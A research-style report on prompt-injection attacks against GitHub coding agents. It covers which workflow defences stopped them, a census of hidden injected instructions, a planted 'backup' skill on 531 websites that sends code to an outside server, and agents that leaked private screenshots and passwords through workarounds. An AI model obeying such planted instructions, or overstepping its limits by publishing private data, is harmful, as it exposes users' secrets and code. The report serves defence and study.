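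OpenAI's definition of an indirect attack covers text that reaches the model through a tool, but not a CLAUDE.md file that the agent's software loads as trusted guidance. A low attack success rate on tests of indirect attacks therefore does not show that a model would resist injection through configuration files. GitInject found several models that refused instructions injected through tools but obeyed those injected through configuration files.

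### What each defence stopped

Because even resistant models sometimes fail, Isbarov and colleagues also tested changes to the workflow. They used the nine scenarios in which the attack arrives in a pull request: four thefts, four corrupted reviews and the billing attack. To measure how much each change impaired normal reviewing, they gave the agents five ordinary review tasks, such as finding a vulnerability or noticing outdated documentation. All nine attacks worked without a defence, so the researchers tested the defences only on models that were vulnerable to the attacks.

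| Change to the workflow | Attacks that still worked, of 9 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 5 |
| Do not store the workflow token during checkout | 6 | 5 |
| Restrict the agent's tools | 5 | 4 |
| Remove Markdown files from the checkout | 3 | 4 |
| Run the agent only for trusted authors | 0 | 4 |
| Let the agent advise but not merge | 9 | 4 |
| Token setting, restricted tools and no Markdown files | 2 | 4 |
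| Those three plus the author filter | 0 | 3 |

One line in the workflow file stops the checkout step from leaving the token on the runner's disk. This prevented three of the four thefts without breaking any ordinary tasks, since a review agent works on files that the job has already copied and doesn't need the stored token to post its comment. Isbarov and colleagues recommend the setting for every repository that uses GitHub's checkout step, with or without an AI agent. A workflow that later pushes commits may have to supply the token in another way. The setting does not protect the key for Google's model, which Gemini CLI holds separately.

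Restricting the agent's tools, especially its shell commands, stopped all four thefts, because each used a command to read the credential. One ordinary task also failed because it needed the shell. The corrupted reviews still worked, because an agent can overlook a flaw without running a command. The billing attack also still worked, because it costs the owner money as soon as the model reads the pull request. In a test with Opus 4.7, a single request of the maximum length cost $1.11 when the model gave the long answer and $0.32 when it refused.

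Removing Markdown files before the agent starts stopped all six configuration-file attacks, because it deletes CLAUDE.md and its equivalents. It also hides legitimate documentation changes from the reviewing agent. Agents also load files in other formats, which a Markdown filter would let through. Gemini CLI can read custom commands from another type of file, and Claude Code Action supports tools written in Python and TypeScript. The researchers did not test attacks through these files. They suggest excluding every kind of agent configuration that comes from an unmerged branch. Maintainers would have to keep updating the list of excluded files, because vendors keep adding to what their agents load.

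Letting the agent advise but not merge did not stop any of the nine attacks from achieving its original goal. The agent could still post a stolen token or a misleading review. The restriction prevents the agent from merging bad code by itself, which gives a maintainer a chance to notice problems the review missed.

Two attacks still worked when the token setting, restricted tools and removal of Markdown files were combined. In one, a pull request's description persuaded the agent to approve flawed code. This attack requires no token, command or configuration file. The other was the billing attack, which only requires the model to run. The results for each defence on its own imply that the token setting and the removal of Markdown files would have left the same two attacks without restricted tools. Restricting the tools may still be worthwhile, because it could block thefts that the researchers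 did not think of.

The author filter stopped all nine attacks because the agent never started. It blocks automated review for anyone outside a trusted list, whether or not their contribution contains an attack. The agents still completed four of the five ordinary tasks, but the filter would block far more ordinary work in a project that receives most of its contributions from outsiders. It also doesn't protect against a malicious configuration file that a maintainer has already merged. When the other three measures were added to the filter, there were no attacks left in this set for them to stop, and the agents completed one fewer ordinary task.

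GitHub can also require a maintainer to approve each run triggered by an outside contributor. This stops an attack only if the maintainer withholds approval, because the agent is as exposed as before in an approved run. Requiring approval also means the project no longer has a fully automatic reviewer.

None of these measures limits which repositories the agent's token covers. GitLost did not require a shell or a token from the disk, so the author filter is the only change in the experiment that would have stopped a stranger from using that agent in the same way.

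## What has been found on live platforms

Researchers and competition entrants wrote nearly all the attacks described so far. The Cline compromise shows that real attackers use the same methods, but a single incident is little evidence of how often they try. To find out, Nakibly and Babo searched GitHub for instructions that people had already planted there. In their November 2026 census of about 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, they found 43 attacks on other people's agents. A few weeks later, the security company Palo Alto Networks reported a different kind of attempt, on 531 ordinary websites.

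### How the census worked

Nakibly and Babo's main dataset is the complete set of 95 million issues and pull requests from June to September 2026, without comments. For comments and earlier months, they used GH Archive, a public record of GitHub events, which added about 47.6 million items dating back to August 2025. GH Archive now misses most GitHub activity, and in August 2026 it held only about 2% as many issues as the researchers' own collection.

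In a trial, searching for phrases typical of prompt injection produced mostly false alarms. The researchers matched 3,721 such phrases against a month of GitHub text. After they excluded the output of review tools and anything by repository owners, 123 candidates remained, of which 116 were false alarms. Many were ordinary English that happened to match. Others were vulnerability reports or discussions that quoted an attack, since people often discuss prompt injection on code hosting platforms.

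The researchers therefore searched for hidden text. Their program extracted HTML comments, which don't appear on the page, from issues, pull requests and comments, and discarded the markers that well-known bots leave. A fast model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then screened every piece of hidden text and was told to flag it when unsure. A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, re-examined what Luna had flagged, using the repository's name and a list of common false alarms. After a check against the projects' own templates, reviewers looked at every remaining item on GitHub, along with its repository and, where relevant, the repository's code.

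| Step | Items left |
|---|---|
| Issues, pull requests and comments scanned | 142,716,078 |
| Contain hidden text | 4,902,477 |
| Flagged by the first model | 34,448 |
| Kept by the second model | 13,141 |
| Not just text from the project's template | 5,251 |
| Aimed at an AI agent, according to the reviewers | 2,281 |
| Attacks | 43 |

The template check alone removed 60% of what the second model had kept. Projects often put guidance for contributors in HTML comments in their issue and pull request templates. GitHub copies the template into each new issue or pull request, so every contributor appears to have hidden the same text. Without the check, one line in a busy project's template could have counted as hundreds of findings, each attributed to the wrong person.

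The reviewers rejected another 2,970 items. Of these, 1,901 were false positives or owners' tests of their own agents, and 1,028 were markers that only conventional software read or for which the researchers found no reader. The rest were 30 attacks on workflows that involved no AI agent and 11 harmless security tests labeled as tests.

The models were particularly bad at recognizing attacks. Terra labelled 1,019 of the 5,251 items as attacks, but the reviewers agreed on only 32. Most of the others were not aimed at agents, and 101 were projects' instructions to their own agents, which tend to be written as commands. Terra also gave a milder label to 11 real attacks, about a quarter of the total. Its count of attacks was more than twenty times the real number.

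Some of the reviewers' decisions were also judgment calls, especially where a security researcher's probe resembled an attack. A second reviewer labelled 243 items without seeing the first labels, and the two settled their disagreements by discussion. Nakibly and Babo don't say how often the reviewers disagreed, but they published a note explaining each finding's label.

### What people hide, and why most of it is harmless

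The 2,281 findings amount to about 16 per million items. Nakibly and Babo compare this with the roughly 13 injections per million pages that Khodayari and colleagues found on the open web.

Two thirds of the findings (1,519) are markers and instructions that projects write for their own agents. Another 374 steer what an agent writes, usually to benefit the person who hid the text. About 40% of these configure a team's own AI reviewer, including 43 that request reviews in Japanese. Self-promotion accounts for 6%. For example, the maker of a program called screenpipe wants every agent to add a promotional header to the files it creates, even in other people's projects.

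The remaining 345 harmless findings restrict contributors' agents. Several OpenHands projects tell agents not to edit a part of the pull request form where a human has to vouch for the testing. A few projects set traps for agents. One asks automated agents to add robot emojis to the pull request's title so that maintainers can see that a machine wrote the pull request.

Agents on the live platform follow some of this text. The company behind fleetdm/fleet uses its template to ask any agent filling it in to name its tool and model, and the agent did so in the pull request that Nakibly and Babo examined. That disclosure is harmless, but an attacker would use the same route to give an agent instructions.

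### The 43 attacks

Attacks make up 2% of the findings, or about one in 3.3 million items. The breakdown below is based on the researchers' list of all 43. The six companies are Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub and Elastic.

| Goal | Attacks | Agents addressed | On projects of the six companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal secrets from the agent's environment | 19 | 9 triage, 5 CI, 2 review, 3 any agent | 11 |
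| Use the agent for a side job | 16 | Any agent | 0 |
| Forge the agent's verdict | 8 | 8 triage | 8 |

Most of the theft attempts targeted credentials. The attackers tried to make the agent print its environment variables, read configuration files or send the workflow token to an outside server. The most elaborate attempt, in Google's Gemini CLI repository, looks to a maintainer like a bug report about special characters in API keys. Its hidden text addresses the project's duplicate-finding agent, names the shell tool that the agent actually has, and tells it to save an encoded copy of the workflow token under a name resembling the agent's normal output. Any later step that printed that value would have leaked the token.

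Nakibly and Babo don't describe any of the 43 as an attempt to obtain the contents of a private repository. The attackers asked for credentials rather than code, probably because a triage agent usually has only a workflow token, which cannot read other private repositories.

The count of side jobs is inflated because one account posted the same bait issue in eleven of its own repositories. The issue asked any agent that picked it up to star all the account's repositories, follow the account and copy the project before fixing the bug. Without these duplicate issues, there are 32 attacks, and 19 of them (59%) are on projects of the six companies.

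In another case, the owner of a small game bot for the chat service Discord uses a coding agent to build features that players request. The bot files each request as a GitHub issue. One player requested a new command that would also award that player a million points, and asked for this part to be kept secret during review. The attack works without any technical trick if the agent treats a user's request as a specification.

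The verdict forgeries target triage agents, which decide what happens to an issue. In a Microsoft repository, an ordinary-looking report contains a fake internal note saying that someone has already reviewed the issue and that the triage agent must let it pass. If a project uses its triage agent to keep hostile text away from a more powerful agent, a forged verdict lets that text through.

Nine of the 43 attacks were tailored to the target agent, naming its actual tools or output fields, which the attackers could have learned from the project's public workflow files. Many attackers also used established accounts. Among the 35 attacks whose author's account still exists, the median account was 2.8 years old when it posted.

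Some of the people behind these attacks may be security researchers, so fewer than 43 may have meant to misuse what they stole. Six attacks send data to services that researchers commonly use to prove that an attack ran, and several target projects that pay for bug reports. Nakibly and Babo still count them as attacks because those services can receive real secrets, and a project cannot verify a stranger's good intentions.

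The number of attacks did not clearly rise over the four months of complete data. The monthly counts were 15, 5, 8 and 4, and eleven of the 15 in June were bait issues. But old attacks do accumulate. On 10 November, 34 of the 43 still had their hidden text intact. The bait account had deleted seven of its own issues, and Microsoft was the only target that had removed one. Some maintainers had closed the issues, but an agent that searches old issues for duplicates can still read the text of a closed issue.

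Maintainers' own files contain even fewer attacks. A search of the READMEs of the two million most-starred repositories found only two distinct attacks, each of which also appeared in a renamed copy of its repository. One was an instruction for visiting agents to buy a cryptocurrency token, and the other was an instruction to run a long download and training job without asking the user. The search found no attacks in a further 250,000 READMEs from newly created repositories.

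### Replaying the attacks against five models

To see whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 offline. They gave each model the issue's title and raw text, a short description of its role, such as triage agent or code reviewer, and four imitation tools for running commands, reading files, adding labels and posting comments. The software recorded the tool calls the model requested but did not carry them out. Each model also received a copy of every item with the HTML comments removed. A response counted as compliance only if the model took the planted action on the original and not on the copy.

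| Model | Followed the attack, of 43 | Gave no answer | Gave no answer with hidden text removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Luna, the smallest and fastest model, followed the instructions in eight attacks (19%), though only partly in one. Four of the eight were thefts and four were forged verdicts, half of all the forgeries attempted. In one theft, Luna called the attacker's server and printed environment variables. Seven of the eight attacks targeted triage agents. These agents run on every new issue, so projects have good reason to choose a small, cheap model for them, and the most exposed agents may well run on the weakest models.

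The Claude models often blocked the attack by returning nothing, which also left the issue unsorted. Opus gave no answer to six items even after the researchers had removed the hidden text. Haiku and Sonnet often did better by completing the ordinary task and pointing out the planted text.

No model followed an attack once the HTML comments were removed. This was almost certain in advance, because the census collected only attacks hidden in HTML comments, so removing the comments removed the attacks. The result confirms that filtering out comments works against this kind of attack, but it does not help predict how models would respond to visible instructions.

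The zeros for the other four models are also uncertain. The researchers tried each attack only once on each model, and because of the bait issues, at most 33 of the 43 texts are different. When 33 attempts all fail, the Wilson interval, used above for GitInject, allows a true success rate of up to about 10%. Attacks that need several steps were scored only on their first step. The real projects' instructions and safeguards may also make their agents easier or harder to fool than the researchers' versions.

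### Hidden markers that anyone can type

The 1,519 findings that projects wrote for their own agents come from 178 projects, and five of those projects account for 56% of the findings. Project insiders wrote 94% of the findings, and the projects' own bots wrote another 3%. In the complete data, the number of projects using such text rose from 11 in June to 69 in September.

In most cases, agents use the hidden comments to coordinate with each other. In the aidevops project, for example, several agents pick up open issues. To claim an issue, an agent posts a hidden comment with its name and the time, waits eight seconds and reads the discussion again. If another agent claimed the issue first, it does not take the issue. In other cases, a maintainer or a workflow leaves instructions for the project's AI reviewer. In roughly a third of the findings, a script reads the hidden comment before any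 model does, for example to send an issue to a particular agent.

A marker is risky because it is plain text in a place where outsiders can write. Suppose Ana's reviewing agent records its approval in a hidden comment on each pull request, and a script merges any request that has one. A stranger could open a pull request and post the same comment. If the script looked only for the text, it would merge the stranger's code, which might then run in a job with access to Ana's secrets. Also checking that the reviewing agent's account wrote the comment would prevent this forgery.

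In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that record an approval, a readiness to merge or a skipped check. They did not examine whether the software that reads these markers checks who wrote them, so they don't know how many a stranger could successfully forge. They saw no attack that copied a marker a project actually uses. The fake note in Microsoft's repository came closest, but its author had invented the format.

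Removing all HTML comments would stop this kind of forgery, but it would also remove the projects' own markers and their instructions to contributors' agents. Nakibly and Babo recommend filtering by author instead, so that an agent receives hidden text from the project's members and bots but not from outsiders. For anything that grants permission, they prefer a signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label.

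### What the census cannot see

The figure of 43 is a lower bound because the researchers excluded visible text, even when an item also contained harmless hidden markers, and did not search code, commit messages or agents' configuration files. They would have missed several of the attacks described earlier. The GitLost issue and the issue that Invariant Labs planted were ordinary visible notes, and Comment and Control put one of its attacks in a pull request's title. GitInject tested pull requests with a planted CLAUDE.md, which is a configuration file.

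This exclusion matters especially for leaks of private code. The known demonstrations that copied private files through an issue used visible, polite requests, while the hidden attacks in the census mostly targeted credentials. Private code may therefore be missing from the attackers' goals in the census mainly because attempts to steal it are less often hidden, rather than because attackers don't want it.

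The census contains no attacks in comments, but its only comments come from GH Archive's small sample. It also lacks the text of pull requests from October 2025, when GH Archive stopped recording it, until June 2026, when the complete data begin. The researchers could not see private repositories, where an attack would require an attacker with account access or a maintainer who pasted in an outsider's text.

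The first screening may also have missed some attacks, and the reviewers never saw what it rejected. The screening model was Luna, the only model that followed the attacks' instructions in the replay. The researchers told it to treat the hidden text as data and gave it no tools, but text that leads a triage agent to call an issue safe might have the same effect on a classifier.

The census's main limitation is that it counts only attempts. Nakibly and Babo found the posted text but did not investigate what the targeted agents did after reading it, so the data do not show whether any of the 43 attacks obtained a secret.

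### A backup guide on 531 websites

Coding agents also read web pages, for instance to look up how a library works. On 5 December 2026, Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, reported that 531 domains were offering agents the same text file. Abbi Labs' *531 websites served AI coding agents a "backup" file* describes the report in detail. The file is called index.md, a name agents often try when looking for a plain-text version of a web page. It is titled "Continuous Project Backups" and is presented as a skill, a set of instructions that teaches an agent how to do a task.

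The task is to copy the developer's project to a server called GitCopies. Git, the version-control program underlying GitHub, usually keeps the project's history on the developer's computer and can send it to any server the user adds to the project's settings. Under the instructions, the agent adds GitCopies as such a server and sends it every branch (a parallel line of work) and tag (a named version). It repeats this at the start of a session, after important changes, before risky ones and at the end, then reports to the user whether the backup worked.

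According to *Самый вежливый вор кода* (Antipov, 2026), such a copy would include old versions of every file the developer had committed to those branches, so a password that someone committed by mistake and later deleted would still be in it. Uncommitted changes and files that Git was not tracking would stay on the computer.

Nothing in the file is hidden, and it does not tell the agent to ignore its instructions or play a role, so a search for concealed text or typical attack phrases would probably miss it. It includes sensible precautions, such as never committing secrets and asking the user before changing an existing server address, which Unit 42 says make the request look responsible. But the file also states that anyone can read from and write to the server without a valid password, which should make a careful reader suspicious.

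Unlike the attacks on GitHub, this attack does not require the agent to have an access token for the private repository, because the code is already on the disk and GitCopies accepts any password. The agent only needs to read the web page, run a command and reach the server, so limiting its GitHub token would not make the developer any safer.

Unit 42 observed the identical files on 3 December and found that GitCopies' domain dated from 1 November. It also found that 521 of the 523 hosts with a recorded address were in two neighbouring address ranges belonging to one hosting provider. From this it inferred that a single hosting operator or a tool shared by many sites had added the file, rather than 531 separate site owners.

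The server's purpose is also inferred. Unit 42 had not connected to GitCopies, so it had not established whether the server was storing anyone's code or who was behind it. Antipov calls the scheme code theft, which is the most natural reading of a request to send private projects to an unknown server with no real password.

The number of victims is unknown and may be zero. According to Abbi Labs, Unit 42 did not know whether any agent had followed the instructions or how long the file had been online. The number of domains is a poor measure of the number of victims, because most were parked, newly registered or gambling sites that a coding agent has little reason to visit. Only 20 were in Tranco's ranking of the million most popular sites. Developers can check their own projects' Git settings for a server named "backup", which an agent that complied would normally have left there. Antipov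 advises anyone who finds an unfamiliar one to replace every secret ever committed to the project.

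## Leaks that agents caused without an attacker

In September 2026, the security company Glow described leaks that, unlike the leaks and attempted leaks covered so far, did not involve text planted for an agent to read. Developers had asked their agents to show reviewers that a visual change worked, and the agents had put screenshots where anyone could download them. Glow's *PixelLeak*, by Yoni Gottesman and Noam Kesten, counts more than 13,000 internal images in over 900 public GitHub repositories, from developers at over 300 organizations.

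Glow does not name the organizations, but says they include one of the world's largest technology companies, a leading AI company and a Fortune 500 travel company. At a manufacturer with more than 100,000 employees, a developer wanted an agent to confirm that a fix to the company's billing screen worked. The agent created a public repository under the developer's personal account and posted its screenshots there. The screenshots showed billing records for a utility company and were still online when Glow contacted the manufacturer.

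### Why a public repository solved the agent's problem

A reviewer can often judge a change to a page's layout faster from before-and-after pictures than from the code. On GitHub, a person adds a picture to a pull request by dragging it into the comment box in a browser. Until September 2026, GitHub's command-line program, gh, could post only text. Developers had been asking GitHub to change this since 2020, according to The Hacker News' *AI Coding Agents Exposed 13,000 Internal Images, Including Billing Records, on GitHub* (2026). Argos' *Media sharing* (2026), which advertises a hosting service for such pictures, noted in August that an agent could not add a screenshot to the pull request it had just opened.

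An agent working in a terminal on a private repository therefore had roughly these options:

| Way to show the screenshots | Could the agent do it? | Would the pull request display them? | Who could see them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload them through the browser | No | Yes | People with access to the private repository |
| Save them in the private repository and embed them | Yes | No, they appear broken | People with access to the private repository |
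| Save them in the private repository and link to them | Yes | No, reviewers have to follow the link | People with access to the private repository |
| Save them in a public repository and embed them | Yes | Yes | Everyone |

Embedded pictures from a private repository appear broken because GitHub's image proxy, the service that CamoLeak exploited, requests them without signing in. The proxy can fetch pictures from a public repository only because anyone can. The developers' credentials allowed the agents to create repositories, so GitHub had no reason to refuse.

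An add-on called *gh-image* could display a picture from the command line without putting it in a public repository. It uploads pictures to GitHub's own attachment store, where GitHub restricts access to those attached to private repositories. But somebody first had to know about the add-on and install it.

### The laboratory reproduction

Glow's researchers repeated the task on a Minesweeper game in a private repository, using Claude Code with the model Opus 5. They asked the agent to change the colour of the header and show the result. It made the change, took two screenshots and created a new public repository to hold them.

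In the recorded reasoning, the agent wrote that pictures from the private repository would appear broken for reviewers. It listed two conditions it had to meet, "reviewers see the images" and "nothing but index.html in the repo". It concluded that it had to host the pictures elsewhere and wrote, "so I created a new public repo". The second condition probably made the leak more likely, because it discouraged the agent from saving the pictures in the private repository and linking to them.

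In the passage that Glow quotes, the agent calls the new repository public but does not discuss who else could open it. It also does not consider telling the developer that it could not attach the pictures, which would have let the developer add them through a browser.

Glow says that agents at many of the affected organizations reasoned similarly, but does not explain how it learned this. It describes only one laboratory run, which shows that an agent can arrive at the workaround by itself, but not how often this happens. According to The Hacker News, Glow's Omer Singer said that the agents in the real cases ran on several models, which the company has not named.

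### gitshot

In other cases, the workaround was an existing tool. At about a third of the affected organizations, Glow found developers who used gitshot, an open-source program that uploads screenshots from the command line. If the developer is logged in to gh, gitshot creates a public repository named gitshot-images under the developer's account. It adds the screenshots to a release, which projects normally use to distribute finished versions of their software.

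The program's developer, vipulgupta2048, warns in *gitshot* that the repository is public by default and tells users not to upload internal dashboards or private data to it. The program also comes as a skill for more than 40 coding agents. Once a user installs the skill, a request to attach a screenshot is enough to make the agent use it.

Glow found over 100 public accounts that had leaked internal work this way. Screenshots from a financial services firm showed its treasury console and a screen for withdrawing dollars on behalf of a named client. Two recordings walked through the console for moving money. At a payments company, four employees each had a gitshot repository.

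Glow says that at several large organizations, the agent found gitshot and used it to get around the limits of gh. The warning is in the same file as the instructions, so an agent that learned the commands there also had access to the warning. In cases where a developer installed gitshot without reading the warning, the mistake was the developer's, and the agent used the program as intended.

In its heading, Glow attributes a third of the exposures to the tool, but the figure underneath is a share of organizations. The share of repositories is probably much smaller. The tool normally creates one repository per account, so 100 or so accounts would hold only about a tenth of the 900 repositories. Agents or developers presumably created most of the others some other way.

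### A workaround that became a skill

In early July, agents working for several engineers at one software company began posting review screenshots publicly. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a skill to use on every development ticket. The agents published over 1,000 pictures and recordings of the company's product, along with written summaries of features weeks or months from release.

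Saving the workaround as a skill made it harder to catch. Without the skill, an agent has to work out where to put the pictures, and might ask the developer or notice the risk while doing so. The skill removes that step. The GitCopies file on 531 websites was also a skill that sent private work to an outside server, but a stranger wrote its instructions, whereas here the agents wrote them and saved them where other agents would trust them.

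### Why the companies did not notice

A company's security team usually monitors the company's GitHub organization. In 93% of the cases, the images were in a repository under an employee's own username, which this monitoring does not cover. In the manufacturer's case, the agent also ran on the employee's laptop.

Scanners that look for leaked passwords read text, not pictures, so they can miss a password visible in a screenshot. Pictures attached to a release don't appear in the repository's list of files, so someone who opens the repository may think it is empty. Reviewers had little reason to be suspicious, because they saw the pictures they had requested displayed in a private pull request.

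Glow therefore advises companies to start with the people who have committed code to their private repositories, including former employees, and to check those people's public repositories, releases and gists. A gist is a short file or note that a user shares through GitHub. Glow also advises replacing any password or token that is readable in a picture.

### How strong the evidence is

The Hacker News points out that Glow has not published how it found or counted the images. Outsiders therefore cannot check its conclusions that the images were internal and that agents published them. A gitshot repository is easy to recognize by its name, but gitshot's developer built the program for "AI agents and humans", so finding one does not prove that an agent uploaded the images. Some developers may also have created public image repositories by hand, since the limitation in gh affected them too.

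Glow sells software that it says can stop agents from taking actions like these, so it benefits if the problem looks large. Its totals may also depend heavily on a few organizations. If the count includes the software company with the shared skill, that company alone supplied about 8% of the images. Glow also gives the number of repositories as over 900 in the text of its report but over 1,000 in the description it supplies to search engines.

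*Nobody attacked. The AI agent published the screenshots itself* (Heaton, 2026) reports that The Hacker News found about 130 public repositories created by gitshot and confirmed from the program's code that it publishes by default. This count roughly fits Glow's figure of over 100 accounts, but it is only a partial check. It may include repositories with nothing private in them, and some affected developers may have deleted theirs after Glow began contacting organizations on 9 September.

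The explanation of how the leaks happened is better supported than the totals, because GitHub confirms that gh could not attach pictures. The extent of the harm is unknown, and Glow has not said whether anyone other than its own researchers downloaded the images.

### What GitHub changed

GitHub had already closed the gap when Glow published. On 1 September, GitHub (2026) announced that version 2.99.0 of gh could attach images and videos to issues, pull requests and comments. GitHub described the feature as a convenience that coding agents could also use, and did not mention leaks.

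The new option gives an agent a private way to do what the developer asked, but it does not work on GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies run on their own machines. GitHub also listed only two kinds of accepted credential, the token from a gh login and the classic personal access token. A developer who had followed GitHub's advice and given the agent a fine-grained token may therefore have had to switch to a broader token or go without pictures. In October, a further update let GitHub's server decide which app tokens may attach files, according to Releasebot's *Github CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026).

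Agents that load an old skill may also keep using the public route until somebody edits the file. The effect of the change on the number of leaks is unknown because Glow gives no separate figures for before and after it.

### Passwords and a missing file

An agent can also expose credentials when it works around a problem. *A missing config file triggered an AI agent to leak passwords* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes an assistant that could not find its configuration file during a routine code review, so it read all of the computer's variables and leaked live passwords. The assistant admitted leaking production passwords and tokens for a personnel system after reading entire configuration files across ten sessions.

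An agent's admission is weak evidence by itself, because a language model can give a convincing account of something that did not happen. But the reported events resemble PixelLeak. In both cases, the agent lacked something it needed for an ordinary task and used whatever its permissions allowed. The PixelLeak screenshots became public because the agent could create a repository, and the agent in this case could read passwords that it probably did not need for a code review.

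### ZCode's uploads

ZCode, a coding assistant from the Chinese company Z.ai, uploaded users' files because of a built-in feature, not a language model's decision. *Your AI Coding Assistant Has the Keys to the Repo* (Smith, 2026) reports that whenever a user was logged in, the program packaged the whole workspace, including its full Git history, and uploaded it to cloud storage. The upload was part of an indexing feature that was on by default, and according to Reuters, users could not turn it off and the privacy policy did not disclose it. A blogger discovered it in September 2026 after noticing unusual disk usage. Z.ai apologized, disabled the uploads, published the assistant's source code and hired outside firms to assess its security. Z.ai said one of the firms confirmed that the stored data was gone. The files had gone to Z.ai's storage, not to a public page. Because the uploads were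 part of the product, Z.ai could stop them for every user with an update, whereas an agent that improvises may choose a different route each time.

### What would have prevented the leaks

The agents in the PixelLeak cases could access private data and post publicly. Untrusted text, the third part of the lethal trifecta, played no role, so filtering it would not have prevented the leaks. Even a model that resists every prompt injection could have published the same screenshots, because it would have been following its user's request.

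A limit on creating public repositories would have blocked the route most of these agents took. *AI Agents Exposed 13,000 Private Developer Screenshots From Hundreds of Companies* (Kavichselvan, 2026) reports that Glow recommends software that blocks four actions or holds them for a person's approval: creating a public repository, pushing to a personal account, pushing to a gist, and making a private repository public. These actions are rare in ordinary coding, so developers may read requests for them more carefully than the routine requests they approve.

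Heaton argues that companies should enforce such limits through permissions rather than through a request in the agent's prompt. An instruction not to publish anything private might have helped, but only if the agent recognized that a screenshot of a billing page was private, which a permission check does not require.

The limit has to cover the developer's personal account as well as the company's. If a company forbids public repositories only within its own GitHub organization, an agent can still create one under the developer's username, where Glow found most of the images. Taking away the agent's GitHub credential could move the leak to another website, because when nobody is logged in to gh, gitshot by default sends the pictures to Catbox, a free file-hosting site.

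## Limiting what an agent can read and where it can write

Access scoping means limiting which repositories an agent can read, which actions it can take and where it can write. It works against both planted instructions and an agent's own workarounds, because the platform refuses a request regardless of why the agent made it. GitHub can limit which repositories an agent reads, which text from outsiders reaches it and where it writes, and can require a person's approval for some actions. Some of these limits are on by default, but many work only if a developer, a workflow's author or an organization's owner turns them on.

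### Which repositories the agent can read

An agent can read only what its token allows. A developer who connects an assistant to GitHub can create a fine-grained token that covers only the repositories the task needs. BeyondMachines' *GitHub AI integration allows attackers to access private repository data* (2025) recommended this the day after Invariant Labs published its demonstration.

For automated workflows, GitHub's *Using at Scale in Organizations* recommends apps over personal tokens, because app tokens renew automatically and allow finer limits. An app token lasts one hour, which still gives a thief plenty of time to download a private repository. The workflow also has to store the app's private key, which it uses to request each new token. An attacker who obtained that key could request tokens for every repository in the installation. Installing the app only on the repositories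 the agent needs is therefore safer than installing it everywhere and naming a few repositories in each token request.

In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a workflow's author can further narrow the agent's access with a list of allowed repositories. Each entry can be a repository name, a pattern that matches, for example, every repository of one owner, or "current" for the repository where the workflow runs. A gateway between the agent and GitHub checks the agent's requests against the list, whether they come through the MCP server or the gh program. According to GitHub, the list can only reduce the access that the token allows.

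A pattern can cover many more repositories than it appears to. In GitHub's example of a maintenance workflow, the list is "myorg/*", which matches every repository in the organization. That setting would not have prevented GitLost, because the public and private repositories belonged to the same organization.

The list also applies only to the agent's GitHub tools. According to GitHub, a workflow can use a separate token to copy other repositories onto the runner. The agent can presumably read those copies as ordinary files, so a workflow author who shortens the list should also check what the job copies.

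| Limit on reading | Who sets it | On by default? | Work it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workflow token only | GitHub | Yes | Reading any other private repository |
| Fine-grained personal token | The developer | No, the developer has to choose it | Contributing to projects where the developer isn't a member |
| App token for chosen repositories | The person who installs the app and the workflow's author | No, the token covers the whole installation | Using a repository that nobody thought to include |
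| List of allowed repositories | The workflow's author | No, the default is "all" | Searching the organization for related code or issues |

Administrators can also decide which repositories may use the Copilot cloud agent at all, which suits an organization that has one especially sensitive project.

### Whose text reaches the agent

GitHub Agentic Workflows has an integrity filter, which ranks text by its author's connection to the project and by whether a maintainer has merged it. When the agent requests an issue or a discussion, the gateway removes everything below a minimum level before the model sees it. The gateway logs each removal, so the workflow's author can check whether the filter is hiding useful reports. The author chooses one of four levels:

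| Minimum level | Text the agent receives | Use that GitHub suggests |
|---|---|---|
| merged | Merged pull requests and commits on the main branch | Reviewing or changing code |
| approved | Also text by owners, members, collaborators and trusted bots | Most workflows |
| unapproved | Also text by past and first-time contributors | Sorting issues from the community |
| none | Everything except text by blocked accounts | Detecting spam |

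On public repositories the default is "approved". On private ones there is no filter by default.

It is hard to sort bug reports from the public at any level above "none". GitHub suggests "unapproved" for this work, but that level excludes people with no previous connection to the project, who write many of the reports. GitHub also tells workflow authors to choose "none" if their triage workflow needs to read issues from everyone. The agent then receives malicious issues as well as honest ones, and GitHub advises against applying the agent's output without review.

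A maintainer can also let a single item through. An outsider's issue counts as approved if it has the approval label chosen by the workflow's author, unless the outsider is blocked or the issue also has a label that the workflow treats as a refusal. An optional feature lets trusted people approve an issue by reacting with a thumbs-up or a heart. These options suit an agent that fixes bugs after somebody has read the report. They are less useful for an agent that sorts new issues, because a person would have to read each one first.

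The ranking depends on maintainers' accounts and judgement. GitHub warns that if an attacker takes over a maintainer's account, the filter will treat the attacker's comments as approved. An outsider's pull request rises to the highest level once a maintainer merges it, although the maintainer may have read the code more carefully than the description. The filter also covers only GitHub content, so it would not remove instructions from a web page.

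Another setting in GitHub's example checks the role of the person who wrote the issue, pull request or comment, and can skip the run before the agent starts. This type of author filter stopped all nine attacks in the GitInject experiment, but it also blocks legitimate reports.

For a developer's own assistant, the nearest equivalent is the GitHub MCP server's optional lockdown mode, which is meant to hide outsiders' text but may hide much more in practice. Classmethod's *Reducing Prompt Injection Risk with GitHub MCP Lockdown Mode* (2026) describes a test by a user who did not have push access to the MCP server's own public repository. The server withheld both issues tested there, one written by an outsider and the other by someone who probably had push access.

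The error messages suggest that the server withheld the issues because it could not check each issue's author. It had asked GitHub for the author's permission level, and GitHub had refused to give that information to the user's token. Withholding an issue when the check fails is safer than showing it, but a developer in lockdown mode may be unable to read any issues on someone else's library, which an agent often needs when that library breaks. The test covered only two issues and one token, so other credentials may give different results.

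### Where the agent can write

The simplest way to limit writing is to switch the GitHub MCP server to read-only mode, in which the agent can read issues, pull requests and code but can't push changes. Classmethod's *Use GitHub MCP in Read-only mode* (2026) says that this mode overrides all other settings, so a write tool stays off even if the developer has enabled it by name. The developer can also load only selected tools, a feature that GitHub introduced mainly to save space in the model's input. Neither setting restricts other programs on the computer, such as GitHub's command-line tool, gh.

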